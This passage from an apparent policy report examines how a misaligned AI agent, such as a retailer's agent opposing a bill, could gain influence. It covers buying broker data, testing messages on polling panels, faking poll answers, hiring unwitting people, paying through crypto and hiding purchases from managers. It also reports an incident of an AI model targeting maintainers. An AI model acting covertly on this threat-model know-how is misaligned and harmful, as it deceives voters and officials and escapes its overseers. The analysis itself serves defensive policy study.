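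Neither measure would normally restrict an AI that buys data through an American company. Both apply only to buyers with ties to a listed country, whatever the AI's goals, and the furniture retailer has no such ties.

California's Delete Act of 2023 created a single website where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data, and required brokers to start processing the requests in August 2026. A broker can't sell a deleted record to any buyer, including an AI. But the system protects only Californians who use it, and it doesn't cover public records or companies that sell data on their own customers.

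The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts duties on buyers of personal data as well as sellers. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, and must usually tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else. Stricter limits apply to data about health, religion and political opinions. A European retailer would be responsible for its agent's purchases even if no manager had approved them. However, regulators often depend on complaints, and an agent that hid a purchase from its managers would be unlikely to notify the people on the list, who may then not know to complain.

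A know-your-customer duty for brokers would help against an AI acting alone, but the retailer would pass the check. Protecting the people most worth targeting may do more. A US law passed in December 2022 lets federal judges, in some cases, stop brokers from selling the judges' personal information. Congress acted after a man found information about a judge online, went to her home and killed her son. Extending this protection to other officials and to engineers who control critical systems would cover few enough people to be practical and would work against any buyer.

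### Leaks, public posts and inference

An AI can get much of the same information without brokers, which is the main objection to treating them as a chokepoint. Hackers have stolen large collections of personal data, including from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. People also publish their own jobs, friends and opinions. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 found the maintainers it targeted by searching GitHub, which is public. AI can also infer what people don't disclose, and Carrella and colleagues note that models that infer personality have made microtargeting easier.

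The objection is strongest for mass persuasion, where targeting people by one rough trait seems to work as well as targeting them by nine. It is weaker for pressure on individuals, because few people post their debts, medical conditions or daily movements, and a model's guess that an official gambles is of little use for blackmail. Leaked files can contain such facts, but they go out of date, while some brokers advertise monthly updates. Controls on brokers would therefore help most if they focused on location, health and financial records.

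Buying data also leaves an invoice that the retailer's accountants could question, whereas reading public posts does not.

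## What could an AI learn from polling panels, and could it distort them?

Campaigns often use polling panels to find out which messages would change people's minds, which personal data doesn't show. A polling panel is a pool of people who have agreed to answer online surveys, usually for pay. A misaligned AI could hire a panel to learn what persuades people, or join one under false names and distort the results that other customers get. Controls on panels would mostly slow the AI's learning rather than stop it, because it has other ways to test messages. Faking a poll looks harder than the most widely quoted figures suggest, at least on panels that choose their members.

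### How panels recruit, pay and check people

Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, for example by answering a social media ad that offers a reward. Only people invited at random can join a probability panel. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its polling methods, explains that Pew posts invitations to addresses chosen at random from a list of US homes.

Pay also differs between the two kinds of panel. A typical online survey pays about $1.50, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, and someone with several opt-in accounts can take dozens or hundreds a day. Pew's panelists take fewer than two surveys a month on average and earn about $11 for each.

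Random recruitment is slow and expensive, and most people decline. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panelists sampled in June answered (3,488 of 4,069), but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join or had dropped out. A rate that low can bias a poll if the people who refuse think differently from those who take part, but an impostor can't use it to join the panel.

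Panels also look for members who rush or lie. Many insert attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, and some compare a member's answers across surveys. Kennedy says that bogus respondents, who click through for the reward, tend to answer "yes" or "approve", and that this has forced news organisations to retract stories based on opt-in polls. All these checks apply to respondents, so they would not affect an AI that paid for a survey.

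### How much testing improves an ad

Message testing means showing several versions of a message to samples of people to learn which persuades best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments that US campaigns ordered in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. The researchers had the testing company's complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold poor results.

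In each experiment, people watched a randomly assigned video, either one of the ads or an unrelated public service video, such as a warning about texting while driving. They then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

| Elections | People per ad | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
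| Presidential, 2020 | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread is a standard deviation, which describes how far a typical ad lies from the average. The 1.4 comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text. Since the spread is about half the average effect, an ad that is 50% better or worse than average is not unusual.

The researchers coded each ad for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and many other features, but could not find a reliable way to predict which ads would work better. Features associated with success in one set of elections often failed in the next. Even an AI that knew the research on persuasion well would therefore gain from testing ads, although it might notice useful features that the researchers didn't code.

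Hewitt and colleagues then simulated a US Senate campaign in which untested ads cost $200 for each vote gained. Making an ad cost $15,000, and testing cost $2.50 per participant. With a $1 million media budget, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that untested ads would have won. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 from untested ads. The best plan was to spend roughly 10–13% of the budget on tests.

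Testing therefore increases the effect of an advertising budget but can't replace one, so a misaligned AI with little money would gain little from it. AI has made ads much cheaper to produce, though, which should help advertisers with small budgets most, because $15,000 per version is a large share of what they can spend.

There are reasons to discount these figures. The researchers estimate that effects measured in a survey are about 100 times larger than effects in the field, where people are busy, distracted and soon forget. The simulation relies on the untested assumption that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion. The archive contains only ads for Democratic candidates and none about issues. However, the researchers reanalysed earlier experiments on policy ads and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again six months later. Four of the eight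 authors have a financial interest in the testing company.

### The testing loop and its limits

To improve a message, an AI would repeat four steps:

1. Write several versions.
2. Have the panel show each version to a random group, and show another group something unrelated.
3. Ask every group the same question and compare the answers.
4. Keep the best version, write new ones based on it, and test again.

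An AI can write the versions and analyse the answers in minutes, so how long a test takes and how much it costs depend on the panel. The main difficulty is telling a real difference from chance, because two groups of people will rarely give identical answers even if two messages work equally well.

Here is an invented example. The furniture retailer's agent has two messages against the purchase-approval bill. After reading message A, 50% of people would oppose the bill, and after message B, 52% would. The agent doesn't know this and shows each message to n people. The typical gap that chance alone would produce is

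√(0.5 / n),

which is 3.2 percentage points when n is 500. The real difference of 2 points could easily vanish or reverse. The table shows what the agent would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, at $2.50 per participant. The last column shows how often a small test, with 500 people per message, would put the better message ahead.

| Real difference | People per message | Cost of the test | Better message ahead in a $2,500 test |
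|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | $7,800 | 94% |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $49,000 | 74% |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $196,000 | 62% |

The $2,500 test would not satisfy a scientist looking for a 2-point difference, but it would let an advertiser choose the better option three times out of four, which is much better than guessing. Real tests can be somewhat more accurate than this, because testers can ask about people's views beforehand and adjust for them.

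Later rounds of the loop bring smaller gains, because the remaining versions are all fairly good and the differences between them are harder to detect. The best-scoring of ten versions has usually benefited from luck, so the agent would overrate it unless it retested that version on new people. Each round also leaves the panel company with a date-stamped copy of the drafts, which an investigator could later request.

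### Could an AI manage without a panel?

An AI could test its messages through live ads instead of a polling panel. It could also have a language model play the respondents, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require a panel company.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 US survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants. They asked it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing each experiment's materials, and compared the simulated answers between conditions. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, and human forecasters did no better.

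*Nature* later published a version of the study with almost 120,000 participants. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 ranked messages well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That error matters little to someone who only wants to pick a message. A more serious limit is that the 70 experiments covered many subjects and included both large and small effects. Ten versions of one ad differ much less in their effects, so a model that can tell a strong message from a useless one may not be able to tell two decent ones apart.

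The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a list. Safety training that only teaches a model to refuse to write them would not prevent this.

A newer test is less favourable to simulation. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those predicted by two simple statistical models. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the statistical models,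 which were fitted to real answers.

When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made simulated people best reproduce individual answers, the estimates of effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. Simulated people also acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. An AI relying on such a simulation could mistake a message that changes opinions for one that gets people to write to their representative. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

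Training on past experiments may help too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, and their best model matched the answers in unseen studies 36% more closely. But this shows only that the model's answers became more realistic, and Li and Ji found that realism is a poor guide to whether a model predicts an experiment's effects correctly.

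Simulation is also weakest on unfamiliar subjects. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that simulated answers came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the paper, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but one would expect the same pattern from models that learn from existing text. Questions about a regional bill on purchases by AI agents would fall into this weaker group.

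An AI could use simulation to discard most of its drafts, then test the few that remain against each other on real people. If panels refused to serve it, it could run those drafts as live ads instead, so denying it access to panels would be a poor way to stop it from testing messages.

### How many fake answers would change a poll?

An AI that joined a panel could change what others believe about public opinion. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) built an AI respondent and gave it 20 kinds of attention check, 300 times each. The AI made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

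It also followed instructions to bias its answers. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party, the share of its answers backing the Republican in the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97%. It still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so pollsters could not remove the biased answers just by checking for too many Republicans.

Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error.

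These numbers are small because the race was close. If the leader is ahead by a share L of n respondents, fake answers for the other side change the order once their number k satisfies

k > L × n.

In a poll of average size, 10 to 52 fake answers would erase a lead of about 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. If a bill had 60% support and 40% opposition, its opponents would need about 320 fake answers to draw level, or one in six of all answers, including the fake ones. A pollster would be much more likely to notice that many.

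The estimate also counts answers but not the accounts needed to submit them. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and then have the panel select them. Suppose an opt-in panel has 100,000 members and picks 1,600 at random for a poll. Each account has a 1.6% chance of selection, so an AI would need about 1,000 accounts to get 16 fake answers into that poll. A survey open to anyone who clicks a link lacks this protection.

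Money is less of an obstacle here than for ads, because panels pay respondents. Westwood's AI respondent cost about five cents per survey, and the typical payment is $1.50. Kennedy imagines a fraudster with a few automated accounts making $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. A misaligned AI could in principle earn money this way while distorting polls, but it would need somewhere to receive the payments, and taking hundreds of surveys would make its accounts easy to notice.

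### Are AI agents already answering surveys?

Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes Westwood as saying, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." His experiments don't show that AI agents have entered panels in any number, and he doesn't claim that AI agents dominate the panels.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood overstates the danger by treating three uses of AI as one. In the first, people use AI to help with their own answers. In the second, a person gives an AI agent the link to a survey and the agent completes it. In the third, an agent keeps up an identity in a panel and answers survey after survey without human help. Only the third kind of agent could distort polls on its own, and Westwood's experiments show only that an agent can complete a survey.

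This criticism is right about what the evidence covers. Panels that manage their own members can check devices, build up a history of each person and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The 99.8% figure doesn't measure how long an account would survive these checks. Westwood also generated most of the answers without entering them into a survey website, to save time. The critics' complaint that he withheld his code is only partly right, because he published the code for generating and analysing answers and kept back only the part that submits them, which is a reasonable precaution.

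The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes the best attempt so far to measure the problem, which Gordon also led. His team collected about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found signs of AI in fewer than 1%, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI chatbots that took the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

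Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the detector. In a trial, it recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But with only 124 human surveys, a false alarm rate of 2% could have gone unnoticed, so the flagged 1% might all be real people. The trial also used only ordinary chatbots and one of Prolific's own agents, so it is weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent designed to hide. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who wasn't involved, called the study "rigorous" and agreed that dishonest humans are the bigger problem.

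A rate of AI answers below 1% is still only partly reassuring. In a poll of 1,600 people, 1% is 16 answers, enough to change the leader in the closest of Westwood's seven polls if all 16 favoured the same side. Fraudsters who want the reward have no reason to agree on a candidate, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas a misaligned AI's answers would all favour the same side. The average rate therefore matters less for such an attack than whether someone is coordinating the AI answers in a particular poll.

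### Which panel controls would help?

Recruitment by postal address is the strongest control. An AI can't add itself to Pew's list, each panelist has one account, and Westwood thinks such panels are probably immune. A panelist could let an AI answer for them, but to supply 52 answers the AI would need help from 52 households that the panel happened to choose. Recruiting this way is expensive, so cheaper opt-in polls will remain common, especially on subjects that no large organisation wants to pay for.

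Opt-in panels can check identity at sign-up. In *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), the panel company Verasight says it requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, and checks where they take surveys. It also limits how many surveys each member can take, and argues that this limit leaves no reason to use a sophisticated AI agent. Verasight is describing its own product, and its argument applies only to someone who wants money. An AI trying to influence one vote might need each account to answer only once.

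The phone check adds little protection by itself, since a US verification cost $0.26 on average in the Cambridge index. Matching members to public records is harder for an impostor to pass, but it shows only that a person exists, not that the person is the one answering. Westwood makes the same point about identity checks in general, and adds that they threaten privacy in surveys on sensitive topics. People may answer less honestly, or not at all, if the panel holds a copy of their passport.

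A cheaper option is disclosure. Westwood wants panels to reveal how often they recheck their members, how many surveys each member has taken recently, how many checks each has failed and whether members are where they claim to be. This would help buyers avoid careless panels and give panels a reason to improve, though it wouldn't keep an AI out. Pollsters could also add a sentence telling readers whether respondents signed up themselves or were invited at random, since polls of people who signed up themselves are most at risk.

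### Why a false poll could matter to officials

Even if voters ignore polls, officials use them to judge what the public wants and how much support they might lose over a decision. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), an advocacy group's review of research, lists surveys of constituents among the tactics that work when lobbying officials directly. The review is a guide for campaigners and doesn't show how many votes such surveys have changed.

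Most issues are polled rarely, and Westwood notes that a single poll can then have a disproportionate effect on news coverage. A strange result is also harder to spot than in a presidential election, when there are dozens of other polls to compare it with. A legislator deciding on the purchase-approval bill might see only one poll of her district. If 400 people answered, with 52% supporting the bill and 48% opposing it, adding 17 fake answers against it would reverse the result. A local poll may also invite a large share of the panel's members in the area, so an AI would need far fewer accounts there than for a national poll.

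The AI might be able to mislead a legislator with polls of real people, without faking any respondents. The retailer's agent could commission a survey asking whether people want "more red tape for small shops" and send the legislator the result. Or it could pay for three polls and publish only the most favorable one. Checking the respondents would not catch either trick, so the legislator would have to ask for the exact questions and find out who paid for the poll.

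## Could an AI get real people and news outlets to speak for it?

An official who doubts a poll may still listen to a constituent at a hearing or an expert in a newspaper. Real people can show a face and documents to pass identity checks that stop software. Some have reputations that make an audience take them seriously. They can also act offline, for example by holding a sign outside a parliament. A misaligned AI would have to hire such people or deceive them into helping. Finding them looks easy, but paying them is harder for an AI acting alone, because most ways of moving money require someone with a verified identity.

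### Marketplaces where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks that software can't do. An agent can search for workers, post a listing and arrange payment through an API or MCP, much as it can buy ads. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. They each judged separately whether every listing raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24 and discussed those, treating a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They then sorted the listings that raised concerns into six types.

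| Type of listing | Number | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts or places in the real world | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Following or commenting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up to financial sites through referral links | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |

These add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total, but the researchers counted 51, or 17%, when they tested ways to screen such listings out. Even the 35 include some mild requests, such as seven listings that asked people to phone a public library about its opening hours. Median pay across all listings, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker. At that rate, hiring 20 people to attend a hearing would cost $500, though someone asked to speak in public might want more.

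It isn't clear how many of the customers were AI agents. About a third of the listings came through connections meant for software, and one account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person can write a script that does this, and the researchers couldn't rule out a human behind any listing. They saw direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users had not approved. This kind of abuse also doesn't depend on AI customers. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on an ordinary freelance site were abusive.

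RentAHuman's listings drew about 51,000 applications, but customers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself at $5 an hour and heard from no one. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for a start-up, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026) still called the site's success symbolic in *Hire a human*. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and the first use it suggests is putting a sign on a busy street corner, which an agent could order for a political message as easily as for a shop.

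Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to find abusive listings. The most productive rule flagged listings that offered many places at low pay, of which 34 were abusive and one was harmless. Another flagged 18 that moved contact or payment off the site. The rest covered requests to open accounts, shared passwords, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, and paid follows. Together the rules caught all 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. This result is optimistic because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, but it does show that the site had not tried even basic screening.

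None of the rules is likely to catch a listing that offers one local shopkeeper normal pay to speak about a bill. The researchers' other proposals to tell workers whether software posted a task and to require a person to approve risky tasks would help more. When the researchers collected their data, the site labelled 300 of the 303 customers "human", including every customer that had used a connection for software.

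Closing such a site would achieve little by itself, because an agent can also hire people through general freelance platforms, as the legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. Controls may work better if they apply to whoever connected the agent, which is usually a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

### Invented journalists and a false think tank

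In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both. People ran the operations, chose their aims and used AI for part of the work.

The Russian operators used an invented leader, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, an organisation in Latin America that claimed to study the region's relations with India. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local employees did research in good faith and wrote much of what the centre published, apparently unaware that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to prepare fake leaks and scripts for fake recordings.

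The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Some of those outlets had little chance to stop them. For example, one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where staff don't review posts before publication.

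OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which describes how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It gave the Russian operation a 5, its highest rating so far. The Iranian operators' articles got a 4, and their social media comments got a 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that across the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, campaigns that got into real news outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

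A high rating doesn't mean many people changed their minds. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) traces the rating of 5 to a single episode. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Local media reported one such event, and after a Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament called for Bandera's admirers to be banned from entry. The unwitting researchers had no obvious part in this. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions, although one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

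The Iranian method would suit an AI acting alone better than the Russian one. To pitch an article, an agent needs an email address, a plausible biography and good prose, and it can produce the last two itself. The Russian method requires paying regular wages to run a research centre. OpenAI was able to investigate both operations because they used a hosted model.

Using real people's names without their involvement seems to bring less influence than getting them to speak. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed scholars who had died before it existed, and an author who didn't know she was listed until the magazine called her. The institute denies that it is a fake think tank. The Council on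 Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the operation's reach as modest, at the low end of level 3.

In another case, an automated news site emailed people under invented reporters' names and published nearly 100 articles containing real people's quotes, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the site's links to OpenAI circumstantial. Whoever set it up, the site shows that AI agents can collect genuine statements from experts and choose where they appear. Because the experts still decide what to say, this method is more useful to an AI that wants to select opinions than to one that needs a particular sentence said.

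### Paid speakers who did not know the client

Influencers already have an audience, and some have promoted a cause without knowing who was paying. In September 2024 US prosecutors alleged that two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known American commentators. The company's founders allegedly told two of the commentators that the money came from a rich European investor, who did not exist. The commentators said they hadn't known about Russia's role. Peace Data, a Russian website that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, also commissioned freelance journalists who didn't know who they were writing for.

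An AI could tell the same kind of story about an investor, since the commentators never needed to meet him. It would have more trouble copying the rest of the arrangement, because the American case allegedly involved founders who knew their backers were Russian and a budget far larger than an agent could take from a marketing account unnoticed.

Public relations and influence firms can put more distance between a client and the person speaking for it, because the speaker deals only with the firm. Some firms will run an entire campaign or teach the client to run one. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola and launched a supervised influence operation as part of the course. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to establish who their clients are, but it generally doesn't require this of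 public relations and influence firms. A careful firm would ask anyway, but the furniture retailer's agent could truthfully answer that it was writing for a furniture retailer.

People can also promote a message without being paid. OpenAI found operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to encourage his criticism of American policy. An AI could encourage people this way at almost no cost, but only those who already leaned toward the view it wanted to promote.

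### How could an AI hold and spend money?

An AI would need somewhere to keep money to pay for any of this, but it can't open a bank account in its own name because it isn't a legal person. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, calls on countries to make banks identify each customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it, or a senior manager if it can find nobody else. An AI that set up a company would therefore still need to give the bank a person's name.

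| Route | Whom the provider must identify | What an AI acting alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The customer, and the people behind a company | Nothing without a human holder |
| Payment company | Much the same, with lighter checks on some low-value products | Little without a human holder |
| Cryptocurrency wallet it runs itself | Nobody | Hold and send funds |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | The customer | Little without a human holder |
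| Another person's account | That person | Spend for as long as the person cooperates |

Cryptocurrency is the exception because a wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate without anyone's permission. In 2019, FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency exchanges. Under the standards, exchanges must identify their customers and, under the "travel rule", pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. These checks therefore happen when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, or the reverse. Most cryptocurrencies also record every payment publicly and permanently. Some issuers of stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them, and a US law of July 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so.

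An AI with plenty of cryptocurrency would still have to find people who accept it. Even on RentAHuman, where workers' profiles include wallet addresses, only 13 of the 303 listings were priced in cryptocurrency. Newspapers, printers and mainstream ad platforms mostly take cards or bank transfers.

The AI's remaining option is to find a willing person. A know-your-customer check establishes who owns an account, but not who is instructing the owner. Banks watch for unusual payments and close accounts that people lend to others, and the lender may face prosecution. Some people take the risk. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. An honest helper would be safer for the AI, such as a freelancer who believes he is buying posters for a trade group and will send in his expenses.

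Companies have also built payment systems for AI agents. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a way for agents to pay with a customer's card. That September, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the customer signs a digital "mandate" setting out what the agent may buy. All three require a customer who already has a means of payment, so they give an AI acting alone no new source of funds. But they make it easier for a company's agent to spend money, and how well a mandate protects the customer depends on its wording. For example, permission to buy "marketing services" up to a monthly limit would cover an advertising campaign against a bill.

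The cryptocurrency systems need no cardholder. With x402, which the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, a website responds to an agent's request with a price and the agent's wallet pays in stablecoins, without an account at either end. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes another system, which appeared in June 2026 and lets agents hire one another, make small payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. An AI could in principle earn money there instead of stealing it. But such systems are best suited to selling data, computing and other agents' work, and an AI would mostly have to get influence over people from sellers in the ordinary economy.

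Financial checks would hardly hinder the retailer's agent, because it already has a budget. The retailer would be better protected if its agent could pay only a short list of suppliers without asking.

### Would so many helpers give the AI away?

Anyone an AI hires could expose it. In 2021 an agency offered French and German YouTubers money to disparage Pfizer's COVID vaccine and wouldn't name its client, and several of them published the offer. According to Obsolete, Build American AI, a group that doesn't disclose its donors, offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED. The automated news site was discovered because one of the people it emailed, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the questions looked odd and forwarded them to a watchdog.

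The risk grows quickly with numbers. If each helper independently has a chance q of going public, the chance that at least one of n helpers does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose each helper independently has a 2% chance of exposing the operation, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 18% with ten helpers, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. The real risk may rise faster as helpers are added, because one public story can lead others to recognise their own part in the operation.

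Helpers may not expose the AI because each may see only a harmless task. The Social Research Center's employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, and had nothing to expose. A helper asked to phone a library about its opening hours can't tell what the answer is for. A helper who is questioned may be able to name only a fake client, which would send investigators looking for a trade group that doesn't exist.

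This is convincing for errands and research, which a worker can do without knowing the aim. It is much less convincing for speaking, because a person who argues against a bill knows the message and knows that somebody paid for it. A legislator can ask about the payment at the hearing, and a journalist can ask afterwards. An AI that hired many speakers would therefore run a high risk of exposure. It would be safer to hire a handful of people who already agreed with the message, which might be enough for a committee vote in a regional parliament.

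## How much do these systems change what people believe and do?

Most figures about influence campaigns measure reach, the number of people shown a message. Persuasion is a change in what those people think, and action is what they then do, such as voting, signing a petition or writing to a legislator. In experiments with real campaigns, even heavy advertising has little effect on voting in a presidential election. Conversations with an AI change opinions much more, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on paid participants. A misaligned AI would therefore be unlikely to change a whole country's opinion, though some of its goals might depend on only a few people or a small margin.

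### How a large audience yields few changed minds

In this invented example, the furniture retailer's agent spends $25,000 on Facebook ads against the purchase-approval bill.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions bought | $25 per thousand | 1,000,000 |
| People reached | Ten impressions each | 100,000 |
| People who look at the ad | Half | 50,000 |
| People who change their mind | 1 in 100 of those | 500 |
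| People who still think so when the parliament votes | 1 in 5 of those | 100 |
| People who write to their legislator | 1 in 50 of those | 2 |

The agent would get a million impressions, but it would pay $250 for each lasting change of mind and $12,500 for each letter. The ad price is about what presidential campaigns paid on Facebook in 2020, and the other rates are guesses. Because the rates multiply, doubling the share of viewers the ad persuades has the same effect as doubling the budget. Message testing raises that share, but it doesn't make anyone look at the ad or remember it.

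### Removing political ads from people's feeds

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a season of political ads by removing them. Meta recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, it replaced every political ad in the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group with other ads. Another group of Facebook users lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using the campaigns' own data. Facebook users who kept all their ads saw political ads 132 times on average.

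The researchers found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, donations, turnout or votes. They could rule out a change in reported turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. Their estimate of votes gained per dollar is less precise. An extra $1,000 of advertising for one side yielded an estimated 14 net votes (a switch from one main candidate to the other counts as two), but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 30. An earlier study estimated that television ads yielded six votes per $1,000, so Facebook ads may have been useless or a better buy than television.

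Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, and most went to people who already supported the party. An AI could spend its whole budget on persuasion, and it might choose a subject on which people have weaker views than they had on Trump and Biden. Allcott and colleagues estimated 0.35 votes per 1,000 impressions for 2020. They also list a study of municipal elections in Mexico, where ads about the incumbent's record produced an estimated 23 votes per 1,000 impressions. The Mexican estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, but a municipal election resembles a vote on a regional bill more than a presidential election does.

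Several of the authors worked for Meta, which had an interest in the result. The academic authors controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

### Eight months of ads

A longer campaign might achieve more than six weeks of ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied one that ran for eight months before the same election. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on ads for Biden and against Trump in five closely contested states, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters. The researchers used official records to compare turnout among 1.7 million targeted voters and 288,000 in the control group. Facebook could match only 60% of the targeted voters to an account, and those voters received an average of 754 impressions each.

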